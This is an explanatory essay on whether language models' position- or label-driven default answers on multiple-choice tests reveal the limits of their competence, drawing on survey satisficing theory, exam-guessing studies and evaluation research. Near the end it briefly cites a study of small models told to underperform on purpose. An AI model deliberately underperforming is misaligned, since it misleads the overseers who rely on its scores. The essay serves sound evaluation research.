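# Do default answers show where a language model's competence ends?

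## How language models answer multiple-choice questions, and what a guess looks like

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Researchers often test what models know with multiple-choice questions because a short script can mark the answers, but a test-taker who cannot work out the answer can still pick an option. People who find a survey or test question too hard sometimes settle for whichever option is easiest to pick, such as the first, a habit that psychologists call satisficing. Language models do something that looks similar when they give a default answer, which is an answer given largely regardless of the content of the question and options, for instance because an option comes first or carries the letter B. If models gave default answers mainly where their knowledge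 runs out, the people who oversee them would have an easy-to-check warning sign.

### From a question to a letter

A language model might be asked, "Which of these planets has the hottest surface? A. Mars, B. Venus, C. Mercury, D. Earth. Answer:". The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat, although Mercury is closer to the Sun. The model processes this text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An evaluator looks at only four of these tokens, the letters A to D. If they get 0.04, 0.60, 0.12 and 0.04, the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as "The". The raw probability of B is 0.60. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines the normalised probability as the raw probability divided by the sum over the option letters, which for B is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. This is B's share of the probability given to the four options.

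To produce the right letter, a model has to settle on an option and then attach the correct letter to it, which researchers call symbol binding. It can fail at either step. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two small models. The classifiers could detect the position of the chosen option just after the model had processed the last option, but could detect the letter only shortly before the model answered. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without moving the option texts, the early signal followed the text and the late signal followed the letter.

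The evaluator also needs a rule for choosing one answer from the probabilities. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to the answer letters, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also uses it. Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by probability, so a model that gives B a probability of 0.75 answers B in about three runs out of four. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token, and at temperature 0 the two rules give the same answer.

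The rule for choosing an answer matters most when a model has little to go on. Suppose a model gives options A to D normalised probabilities of 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.24 on every question of an exam. Sampling would pick each option about a quarter of the time, while greedy choice would pick B every time. A long run of Bs under greedy choice can therefore come from a slight preference for B, and the run doesn't show how strong that preference is.

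Many developers do not let outsiders see the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), which introduces a benchmark built on fables, reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but the interfaces for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models returned no such list. Researchers can instead ask the same question repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and used the frequencies in place of the probabilities.

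### Answering at once and reasoning first

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought. The written steps then become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. How much this helps depends on the material. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Qwen-7B's score rose from 16.8% to 84.3% on a set of mathematics problems when it reasoned first, and from 74.1% to 78.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

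Answering directly and reasoning first are hard to separate in practice. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. One was to ask for the final answer alone, without restricting what the model wrote. The other was to write the opening of the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. When merely asked, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on grade-school mathematics, and 63% of those long answers contained a step of reasoning. Each ten-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. Merely asking for short answers therefore lets in more reasoning on hard questions, where it obscures the result most. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

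When a model reasons before answering, neither the raw nor the normalised letter probability gives the probability of its final answer, because both describe only the first token of the reply. The first token can mislead even in a short reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option letter but the model's answer is C.

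### Chance level, and four models that answer the same question

Chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 1/n with n options, or 25% with four. Scores on small sets of questions vary around this average. On 100 four-option questions, a random guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), about 4.3, so any score from 17 to 33 would be unremarkable. A model that always answers "B" also scores about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters. Ordinary marking gives a lucky guess the same point as an answer based on understanding. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies this old complaint from educational testing to language models. One remedy is to deduct 1/(n−1) of a point for each wrong answer. With four options, a blind guess then earns 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0 points on average. This removes the reward for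 guessing but does not identify which answers were guesses.

Showing the question a second time with the options in another order gives more information. Here are four imaginary models and the planets question.

| Model | Order 1: A Mars, B Venus, C Mercury, D Earth | Order 2: A Venus, B Earth, C Mars, D Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | B (Venus) | A (Venus) |
| Guesses at random | any letter, say D (Earth) | any letter, say A (Venus) |
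| Always says "B" | B (Venus) | B (Earth) |
| Is confidently wrong | C (Mercury) | D (Mercury) |

In the first order, the model that has learned the answer and the model that always says "B" both correctly choose Venus. In the second, the always-"B" model changes its answer from Venus to Earth, because its choice doesn't depend on what the options say. Such a change in the chosen option is an order flip. The confidently wrong model chooses Mercury in both orders, just as the model that has learned the answer chooses Venus in both. Reordering the options therefore doesn't reveal the wrong model's error, which can be found only by checking the answer key.

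The random guesser is hard to identify because its answers can look like those of any of the others. No planet keeps its letter between these two orders, so a guesser names the same planet twice in a quarter of cases, gives the same letter twice in another quarter, and changes both in the remaining half. In one case in sixteen, it answers Venus both times and appears to know the answer. Two showings can therefore suggest how a model is answering, but they can hardly establish it.

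Some real models behave much like the always-"B" model. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) describes 13 small models that most often chose option A, which read "Yes". When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 kept answering "A", whatever text was beside it. Those models are now old, and were weak even at the time.

Guesses are often better than random. Someone who can rule out Earth and Mars and then tosses a coin between Venus and Mercury will be right half the time. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the answer options without the question. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on grade-school science. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on crude cues, such as which number looked "messiest",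 but more often they recalled facts about the options or worked out what the missing question must have been. A model can therefore score above 25% without having what it needs to answer properly, and its choices still depend on what the options say.

### What one wrong answer leaves open

If a model answers "Mercury" when asked which planet is hottest, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may have guessed, or it may hold the false belief that the planet nearest the Sun must be the hottest. It may also have misread the question as asking which planet is nearest, or settled on Venus but given the wrong letter.

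In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors by whether the model had the relevant knowledge and how certain it was. They put factual questions to three mid-sized open models. They counted the knowledge as missing if a model consistently failed a question asked directly, and as present if it consistently succeeded but went wrong when the same question came in a different setting. To check the sorting, they adjusted the models' internal activations in a way that can help only if the model has the knowledge. This removed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others. The models were highly certain of some of the answers they got wrong despite having the knowledge, so a wrong answer need not come from ignorance or uncertainty.

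Misreading is common too. In *CMMU*, a Chinese school-exam benchmark with pictures, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the older model GPT-4V reason through 500 multiple-choice questions and then classified its mistakes. Faulty reasoning made up 35%, misread images 27% and misunderstood questions 13%. In one case the model invented a value that was not in the question but still chose the right letter. It got no credit, because the benchmark rotates the options through every position and credits a question only if the model answers correctly each time. This catches many lucky guesses, but a model can also fail because it holds a stable false belief rather than because it is guessing.

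### Difficulty and the competence limit

Testing whether default answers are more common on hard items requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on those answers. An item's difficulty is how likely a given model or population is to get it wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of other models that fail the item. When one model in a pool of eight is under study and five of the other seven fail an item, the item's difficulty is 5/7, or 0.71. Leaving out the model under study avoids circular reasoning, in which its own mistakes make an item count as hard and that difficulty is then used to explain the mistakes.

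In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method, item response theory, which comes from school testing. They fitted it to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Each model gets an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−β))), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. This version of the formula has no floor for guessing, so the predicted chance of success on a very hard item approaches zero, even though a blind guesser with four options would still get 25%.

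Difficulty in this sense depends on who is answering, so a teacher's sense of what is hard is a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. Kordi and colleagues found little or no relation between their scores and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Bao and colleagues found moderate agreement, with rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of mathematics problems. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

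A model's competence limit marks off the items on which it does no better than guessing when asked in a particular way. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gives a clear example. On French trivia topics that the models knew badly, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed near the random baseline at every level. Any one answer is either right or wrong, so finding the limit takes a group of similar items or many repetitions. The limit also depends on how the question is asked. Qwen-7B could solve most of the mathematics problems that it failed when answering at once, provided it could write out its steps. A claim that a problem is beyond a model's competence is therefore incomplete without a description of how the evaluator asked the question.

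### Two questions that are easy to confuse

He et al. assume that a model that guesses will show position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The assumption is plausible. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, the models that favored one letter most were those that scored at chance and those not trained to follow instructions. One mostly picked D, another C, and another B. But this compares weak models with strong ones, so it doesn't show whether a single model gives default answers only on the items it cannot do.

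The first question is whether position-driven defaults are more common on items beyond a model's competence limit than on items within it. If they are, hard items produce defaults, but it doesn't follow that defaults reveal hard items, which is what an overseer needs. The experimenter measures P(default | beyond the limit), while the overseer, who sees a default without knowing how hard the item was, wants P(beyond the limit | default).

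A model can give default answers much more often on items beyond its limit than on items within it, even though most of its defaults fall on items within it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model faces 1,000 items, 100 of them beyond its limit, and defaults on 60% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900. That makes 60 defaults beyond the limit and 90 within it, so an overseer who treats each default as a sign of trouble is right 40% of the time. This is much better than the 10% expected from picking items at random, but most of the alarms are still false. If half the items were beyond the limit and the two rates stayed the same, there would be 300 defaults beyond it and 50 within it, and the overseer would be right 86% of the time.

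## What satisficing theory predicts for people, and what carries over to models

The expectation that default answers are more common on hard questions comes from survey research. Herbert Simon wrote about satisficing in the 1950s as something people do with many kinds of problems. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to questionnaires, and Krosnick developed it into a fuller theory in 1991. On this theory, people give poorer answers to hard questions to save effort. Language models have no obvious effort to save, so the prediction carries over only if it holds for some other reason.

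### Four steps, and ways of cutting them short

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides answering a question into four steps. A respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgment, and picks the option that best fits the judgment. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, had earlier described the same sequence for questions about attitudes. For example, someone asked how satisfied they are with the local bus service has to decide whether the question covers fares as well as punctuality, recall some journeys, weigh late buses against cheap tickets, and choose between "fairly" and "very" satisfied.

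A person who does all of this thoroughly and without bias is optimising. Krosnick lists many motives for optimising, including self-expression, intellectual challenge and the wish to help governments make better decisions. But some people agree to a survey almost automatically, or because a university course requires it, and others start out willing but get tired as the survey goes on.

Such people can satisfice weakly or strongly. In weak satisficing they go through all four steps with less care, so the bus passenger might think only of this morning's journey and take the first option that sounds about right. In strong satisficing they skip the memory search and the judgment. They look in the wording of the question for an answer they could defend if challenged, and if they find none, they choose arbitrarily. Krosnick treats optimising and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum.

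According to satisficing theory, a respondent may choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts (acquiescence), or give every item in a list the same rating. Others choose a safe answer, such as the middle of a scale, the status quo or "don't know", and a few may pick at random.

Only some of these are default answers. A person who marks "agree" beside every statement gives an answer that hardly depends on content, but a person who takes the first *acceptable* option has used the content to reject the options above it. If a question asked for the hottest planet and the first option wasn't a planet, even a lazy reader would move on to the second. In weak satisficing, position therefore affects the choice only among plausible options, and a researcher who looks for someone always choosing the first option would miss most weak satisficing.

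### Difficulty, ability and motivation

According to Krosnick, respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation. Difficulty here means the amount of mental work, which depends on how hard the question is to interpret, how hard the information is to retrieve, how fast the interviewer reads, and whether anything distracts the respondent. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having already formed an opinion. Motivation depends partly on how much the topic matters to the respondent, whether they believe the survey is useful, and how tired they are.

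Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys* (2019), a review written with three colleagues, quotes the formula that Krosnick proposed in 1991:

P(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The terms a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how much each condition counts. Because ability and motivation are in the denominator, a rise in difficulty increases satisficing more for people who have little of either. For example, with invented scores and all three weights set to 1, raising difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the probability of satisficing from 0.1 to 0.2 for a person whose ability times motivation is 10, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for a person whose product is 4.

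The formula can't be literally right, since a difficulty of 5 would give the second person a probability of 1.25. It is better read as a claim that each of the three conditions moves the probability in a particular direction, and that their effects multiply instead of adding up.

### Why early options gain on paper and late ones by ear

The theory's most distinctive prediction is about the order of the options. Before the theory, the evidence seemed inconsistent. Some studies found that people favored the first options (a primacy effect), others found that they favored the last (a recency effect), and others found no effect. Krosnick found a pattern in these results by separating questions that people read from questions that they hear.

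People reading a list usually start at the top and consider one option at a time. They tend to look for reasons in favor of an idea before reasons against it, and most survey options are reasonable, so they soon find some support for the first one or two. By then they may be tiring, and thoughts about the early options interfere with thinking about the later ones. Those who stop at the first satisfactory answer never fully consider the last options.

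When an interviewer reads the options aloud, however, respondents hear each new option before they have had time to think about the previous one. Only the last option is followed by a pause, and it is also the most likely to still be in short-term memory. Krosnick therefore expects mostly recency effects, with a few primacy effects because early options have some advantage in long-term memory.

The studies Krosnick reviewed fit this well. Every order effect found with written options was a primacy effect, and nearly all those found with spoken options were recency effects. This pattern holds for questions whose options are separate categories, such as whether unemployment or inflation is the country's worst problem. On rating scales, people seem to take the first point within the range they could accept, and two studies found primacy effects even when interviewers read the scale aloud.

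More attention does not always help an option. Thinking longer about a highly implausible option only exposes its faults, and an option can look better or worse depending on the one before it. Which position has an advantage therefore depends on the format, the respondent's memory and what the options say.

### How well the theory has done

An order effect alone does not show that people are saving effort, because the theory also requires the effect to grow under the three conditions. Several studies in Krosnick's review found that it did. Order effects were stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. In 1927, Mathews found them stronger on harder questions and among tired respondents. In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, a strong recency effect disappeared when the researchers first asked other questions on the same topic, which presumably brought the respondents' knowledge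 to mind and made the question easier. This result is especially useful because the researchers changed the difficulty themselves instead of comparing people who might differ in other ways.

Other predictions failed. Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that order effects were no stronger among people who were less sure of their opinions or cared less about the topic. On rating scales, the effect was no stronger with faster interviewers or for questions placed later in the questionnaire, when people should have been more tired.

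The 1987 study by Krosnick and Alwin also had mixed results. It used the 1980 General Social Survey, which interviewed 1,468 American adults face to face. A random third of them rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts. But parents, who ought to care more about the topic, varied theirs no more than people without children.

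Identical ratings are also ambiguous, because a conscientious person might believe that all 13 qualities are extremely important. Krosnick and Alwin did not measure effort directly, but they showed that the uniform answers affected the survey's conclusions. Earlier research had found that people who value self-direction in children tend to put less weight on conformity. The correlation between the two values was −0.12 in the full sample and strengthened to −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people whose ratings varied little.

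Round numbers are another kind of easy answer, given to questions about money. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) found more rounding on harder questions and among people with low ability or low motivation. People rounded less when they used their financial records, which meant they had less to remember.

Roberts reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. These totals combine effects that support the theory with effects that run against it. The following table separates the two for five common signs of satisficing. One article can count in both of the last two columns.

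| Sign of satisficing | Articles | With an effect that fits the theory | With an effect that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring early or late options | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Choosing the middle of a scale | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Agreeing regardless of content | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Giving every item the same rating | 37 | 15 | 12 |

Order effects are well supported, but the idea that the conditions multiply has less support. Only half of the 64 articles that examined more than one condition reported a significant interaction between them. Counting articles gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, and journals tend to publish positive results, as Roberts points out.

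Roberts makes a more serious criticism of how researchers use the theory. Few of them measure satisficing directly, and most infer it from the answers it is supposed to explain. When the expected pattern is missing, they tend to conclude that nobody in that survey was satisficing rather than that the theory is wrong, and this reasoning makes the theory impossible to disprove.

### Acquiescence and "don't know"

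Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, shows how strong a default can be in people. Krosnick describes experiments in which people had to guess which answers the experimenter had in mind, without being given any questions. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". When people were given real statements, an average of 22% across seven studies agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%.

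Effort is only one possible explanation for acquiescence. Some psychologists attribute it to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists to deference toward an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick argues that these accounts can't explain why people acquiesce more when a question is difficult, they are tired, or researchers have encouraged them to guess. The mixed results in Roberts's table suggest that several causes operate at once.

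A more serious problem for using defaults as a warning is that people who answer "don't know" may have an opinion. Krosnick cites two studies in which researchers pressed such people for an answer and got valid views that helped to predict other things about them. Offering a "don't know" option also did not make survey data more reliable. If people default to save effort, their defaults show where they stopped trying, and they may know a good deal more.

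### Guessing in exams

Exams are a closer parallel to testing language models. The questions have right answers, and candidates usually want to do well. A candidate who has thought hard about a question and still can't answer it may pick an option for its position. This is not satisficing in Krosnick's sense, because the candidate was not trying to save effort. If exam guesses cluster on certain positions, people can default to those positions even when they are trying their best.

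There is evidence that guesses cluster. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, found that people answering a single, isolated question preferred the middle positions to the first and last by as much as three or four to one. This contradicted the leading theory of the early 2000s, which was that guessers choose among the options at random, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*. Test writers also preferred the middle positions when deciding where to put the right answer.

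The preference for middle positions was much weaker in real tests. In a typical test with four options, about 55% of wrong answers were in the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected if position made no difference and the right answers were spread evenly. Questions with the right answer in the middle were easier and separated strong candidates from weak ones less well. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), summarizing this work in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, add that the advantage of a middle position grew with the difficulty of the question. Attali and Bar-Hillel attributed this to more guessing on hard questions. This increase with difficulty is the human result closest to the pattern proposed for models.

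Some testing experts go further and read individual answers this way. Hawkins (2019), in *Testing anxiety, boredom & guesses*, an article about the testing researcher Steven Wise, describes avoidance of the top and bottom options as a "tell" that an answer was a guess. The 55% figure suggests that it is weak evidence of guessing. Even if every wrong answer in those tests was a guess, guesses landed in the middle only 1.1 times as often as they would have if position had no effect.

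Even the five extra points may not all come from guessing. In *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, Lions, Monsalve and colleagues (2021) examined 110 Chilean university entrance tests, each with 80 five-option questions. The most tempting wrong option was most often in position C and least often in position E, perhaps because test writers think of their best wrong options first and leave them in that order. Candidates who choose the middle may therefore be responding to the content of the middle options. Lions and colleagues identified the tempting options from the candidates' choices, so a preference for the middle could have influenced the classification. But the pattern remained when they counted only wrong options that were chosen more often than the next most popular one by at least five percentage points.

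Experiments avoid this problem by presenting the same options in different orders. Hohensinn and Baghaei analyzed an Iranian entrance examination for master's programs in English, taken by 21,642 people. The organizers had randomly given each candidate one of four booklets that differed only in the order of the options. Questions became very slightly harder as the right answer moved toward the end. Moving it from first to last place increased difficulty by 0.067 on the log-odds scale, which would lower a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 48.3%. Hohensinn and Baghaei found no sign of an advantage for the middle positions.

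The experiment shows that position mattered little over the whole test, but not whether it mattered more on questions where candidates were guessing. The statistical model behind the figure assumes that position matters equally on every question. The average effect could be tiny even if position had a considerable influence on a few hard questions and none on the easy ones.

Other studies also found small effects or none. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) reports two experiments in a Chilean national test with 195,715 candidates. Questions were slightly easier when the right answer was at A rather than E, and when the most tempting wrong option came well after the right answer. In 1994 Cizek gave 759 medical examinees 20 questions that shared a list of 30 options, arranged in one of two orders, and found no relation between the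 position of the right answer and difficulty. Holzknecht, McCray and colleagues, in *The effect of response order on candidate viewing behaviour and item difficulty*, report evidence that position may matter in a listening test.

The position people favor therefore depends on the setting. Survey respondents lean toward the first option when they read the list and the last when they hear it, people guessing on isolated questions lean toward the middle, and candidates in large exams slightly favor early options. Researchers can't use these findings to predict which position a language model will favor.

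### What has a counterpart in a model

Ability is the easiest part of the theory to apply to models. A model's score on a large set of similar questions measures its ability about as well as a test score measures a person's. Krosnick's formula divides difficulty by ability, while item response theory subtracts difficulty from ability, so both compare an item's difficulty with the respondent's ability.

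Difficulty also has a counterpart in models, but with a different meaning. For Krosnick, a difficult question is one that takes a lot of mental work. For a model, it is usually one that the model is likely to get wrong. A question can be difficult in one sense but not the other. Adding up a long column of small numbers is laborious, but a patient person will get it right. Answering "Mercury" from a false belief takes no work, yet the question counts as difficult by its error rate. That answer isn't a default answer either. The prediction concerns items on which the model has little basis for an answer, and these are only some of the items it gets wrong.

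The four steps apply only loosely to models. Wong and colleagues found signs that small models settle on an option before they attach a letter to it, which resembles the division between judgment and response. But in the standard design, a model that answers immediately passes every token through the same layers, whether the question is about the capital of France or an obscure treaty, so it can't save work by skipping the memory search. It can do all the usual computation and still have no basis for favoring one option over another.

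The explanation of order effects transfers no better. People may stop reading a list before the end, or forget the beginning of a list they hear. A typical language model processes every option before it answers and can draw on all of them. Order may well still matter, because the model can take earlier options into account when it processes later ones, but this involves neither fatigue nor forgetting. The human mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect either primacy or recency in models.

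Nothing in a model clearly corresponds to motivation. An instruction such as "think carefully, this matters" changes the text a model processes and may change its answer, but this doesn't imply that the model cares more. Fatigue is also absent when an evaluator asks each question in a new conversation, because the model is the same for the thousandth question as for the first. In a long conversation, earlier questions and answers remain in the text and can affect later answers. The results might look like fatigue, but clearing the conversation would remove the effect.

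In a model, the closest parallel to a person's wish to save effort is a limit on reasoning. A developer or user can cap the number of tokens that a model writes before it answers, and a developer can train a model to keep its reasoning short. A tight cap does more harm on problems that need many steps, much as low motivation has a larger effect on difficult tasks in Krosnick's formula. But a satisficing person decides when to stop, while someone else usually sets a model's cap. The parallel is closer for a model that has learned to adjust the length of its own reasoning.

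Ariel and colleagues got longer answers on harder problems. This is some evidence against satisficing, because people who satisfice would be expected to take shortcuts on those problems. It isn't conclusive, since a model may write more on a hard problem and still write less than the problem needs.

The formula's predictions for models depend on how we treat motivation. If motivation is constant, the probability of a default still rises with difficulty and falls with ability. If a model counts as perfectly motivated, the denominator grows without limit and the model should never default. If it has no motivation, the formula divides by zero. The theory therefore doesn't cover someone for whom effort is not an issue, and any prediction about models needs support from another source.

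### Do models show human survey biases?

Some researchers, such as He and colleagues, have applied the human pattern to models without stating the theory behind it. Others have asked models the kinds of questions that produce biases in people.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes in wording and order that are known to shift people's answers shift the answers of nine models in the same way. In general they did not, particularly in models trained further on human feedback. Even where a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted in response to changes that make no significant difference to people, such as misspellings.

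*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that models' biases resemble people's. The study gave nine models many altered versions of questions from the World Values Survey, and all nine favored the last option to some degree. People favor late options mainly when they hear them, and tend to favor the first option when they read. Because the models received the questions as text, Krosnick's explanation of why people favor late options does not fit them.

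Acquiescence, people's tendency to answer "yes", does not transfer reliably to models either. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. A model can therefore have a default on yes/no questions that differs from the human one, and politeness is unlikely to explain it.

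The clearest case of models with no basis for an answer comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The researchers gave dozens of models questions from a United States census survey, which asks people about their own lives and households. A language model has no household, so content could hardly decide its answer. The answers instead depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, with a tendency toward the letter A. When the researchers randomized the order to cancel this out, the answers were spread close to evenly over the options.

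All four studies used models that are now old. They also relied largely on questions about opinions or personal circumstances, which have no right answer for a model to know, so they can't show whether defaults become more common as factual questions get harder. But given their results, we can't safely assume that a model will share a particular human bias because it learned from human writing.

### The prediction without the motive

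Exam guessing is a better basis than survey fatigue for predicting how models behave. A candidate who doesn't know the answer must still mark something, so even a weak preference for the middle options can decide the choice. The same could happen in a model with a slight bias toward one position or letter, if the content of the options gives it little reason to choose another. This would require an existing bias, but no wish to save effort. How training might produce such a bias is a separate question.

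When a single model is asked in a fixed way, the share of its answers that follow position or label should rise as items become harder for it, because it has less to go on. On the same items, a weaker model should default more often than a stronger one, provided that their leanings are about equally strong. A weak model with no leaning would spread its guesses across the options, and a strong model with a marked leaning might default more often than its ability suggests. The prediction doesn't specify whether a model will prefer the first, middle or last position, so a researcher has to find that out separately for each model.

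The prediction does not cover confident errors. Motivation and fatigue do not carry over from people to models, so it would be surprising if a model gave more default answers late in a series of unrelated questions, each asked in a new conversation. The prediction would fail if a model with a measurable leaning toward a default answer followed that leaning as often on items it reliably answers correctly as on items where it scores no better than chance.

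## What counts as a default answer, and how to measure one

To test this prediction, researchers need a way to recognise default answers, which a model gives largely regardless of content. A "B" in reply to the planets question is a default if the model would also have answered "B" with Venus elsewhere in the list, or to a question about French rivers. Researchers therefore change the content or its order and check whether the answer stays the same.

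The word "largely" allows for degrees. Like a weak satisficer, a model might rule out some options and choose among the rest by their position. Its answer is only partly a default, and a researcher who counts defaults has to decide how to treat it.

### Habits and errors that look like defaults

Label bias and position bias can both cause default answers. A model with a label bias favors B because of the letter, and a model with a position bias might favor the second option because it is second. B is normally the second option, so the two models give the same answers until someone changes the labels. If the options are labeled B, D, A and C from top to bottom, the model with the label bias chooses the first option, and the model with the position bias chooses the second, which is now D. Neither bias makes every answer a default, because a model that slightly favors B may still choose an answer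 such as Venus wherever it appears.

A random guesser also ignores content, but position and letter don't predict its answers. Default answers also differ from instability between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two texts is better, defines consistency as how stable a model's verdicts are when it judges the same pair repeatedly under fixed conditions. A model that always says "B" is perfectly stable by this definition. An unstable model may change its answer after a reordering for reasons unrelated to the order.

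A model's accuracy can stay nearly constant across runs even when its answers to individual questions change. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) ran 899 questions 20 times on each of eight models, and no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.43 percentage points. A model would have that same standard deviation if, in each run, it chose between a right and a wrong option with equal probability on about 60 questions and answered the rest identically.

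A stable false belief is easy to mistake for a default because both repeatedly produce the same wrong answer. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) asked each question five times in *SCOPE*, a method for testing models without rewarding their position biases, and took five wrong answers as a sign of a misconception. But the five prompts were identical, so a model that tends to choose the third option could produce the same result. Changing the order of the options between runs would distinguish a false belief from a default, as it did with the planets question.

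### A preference for the longest option

Some models favor long options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models that match photographs to written descriptions. GPT-4o wrote long and short versions of each description and was also one of the models tested. On photographs of birds, with the species names left out, it chose correctly 62.8% of the time when all four descriptions were short, but 45.2% of the time when the three wrong descriptions were long and the right one was short.

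Accuracy rose to 92.8% when the right answer was long and the wrong ones were short. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because the longer description gave the model more features to check against the picture. The fall to 45.2% is better evidence of a length bias, because the right description was equally short in both conditions.

A model that always picks the longest option isn't giving a default answer, because its choice depends on the text of the options, though not on their meaning. Reordering the options doesn't reveal this pattern, because the model still picks the longest one wherever it appears, just as it would still pick an option it had chosen for its meaning, whether right or wrong. An evaluator has to rewrite the options at different lengths to detect the pattern.

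### Position in a list and position in a document

Researchers also use "position bias" for a problem with long documents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, studied both kinds. In their document test, a model received 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers moved that document between five places from first to last. In their multiple-choice test, they moved the right option through A to D. For both tests they reported the gap between the model's best and worst accuracy:

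Δ = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

The two gaps mean different things. A model that overlooks the tenth document has missed evidence. It may then have no basis for an answer and fall back on a default, but the document's position doesn't determine which option it picks. Only a bias toward a position in the list of options, or toward a label, determines that.

### Measuring a batch of answers

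The simplest measure is the share of answers at the most common position. If a model answers 100 questions and says "B" 55 times, the share is 55%. This leaves out how the other 45 answers are spread, which response-position entropy includes. If pᵢ is the share of answers at position i and there are n options, then

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

The result is 0 when every answer is at one position and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) used both measures on small models told to underperform. Its findings are little evidence about models that are trying to answer correctly, but the measures work on any batch of answers.

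Neither measure needs an answer key, but both can mislead if the right answers are unevenly placed. On a test where the right answer is always C, a perfect model's answers have an entropy of 0. The evaluator should therefore balance the positions of the right answers, or rotate the options.

Entropy also falls only slightly when a bias is moderate. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly, Zheng and colleagues found that the older model llama-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time. It chose A more than twice as often as D, yet the entropy of these shares is 0.97. On the full test, its accuracy was 68.2% when the researchers put all the right answers at A and 41.2% when they put them all at D.

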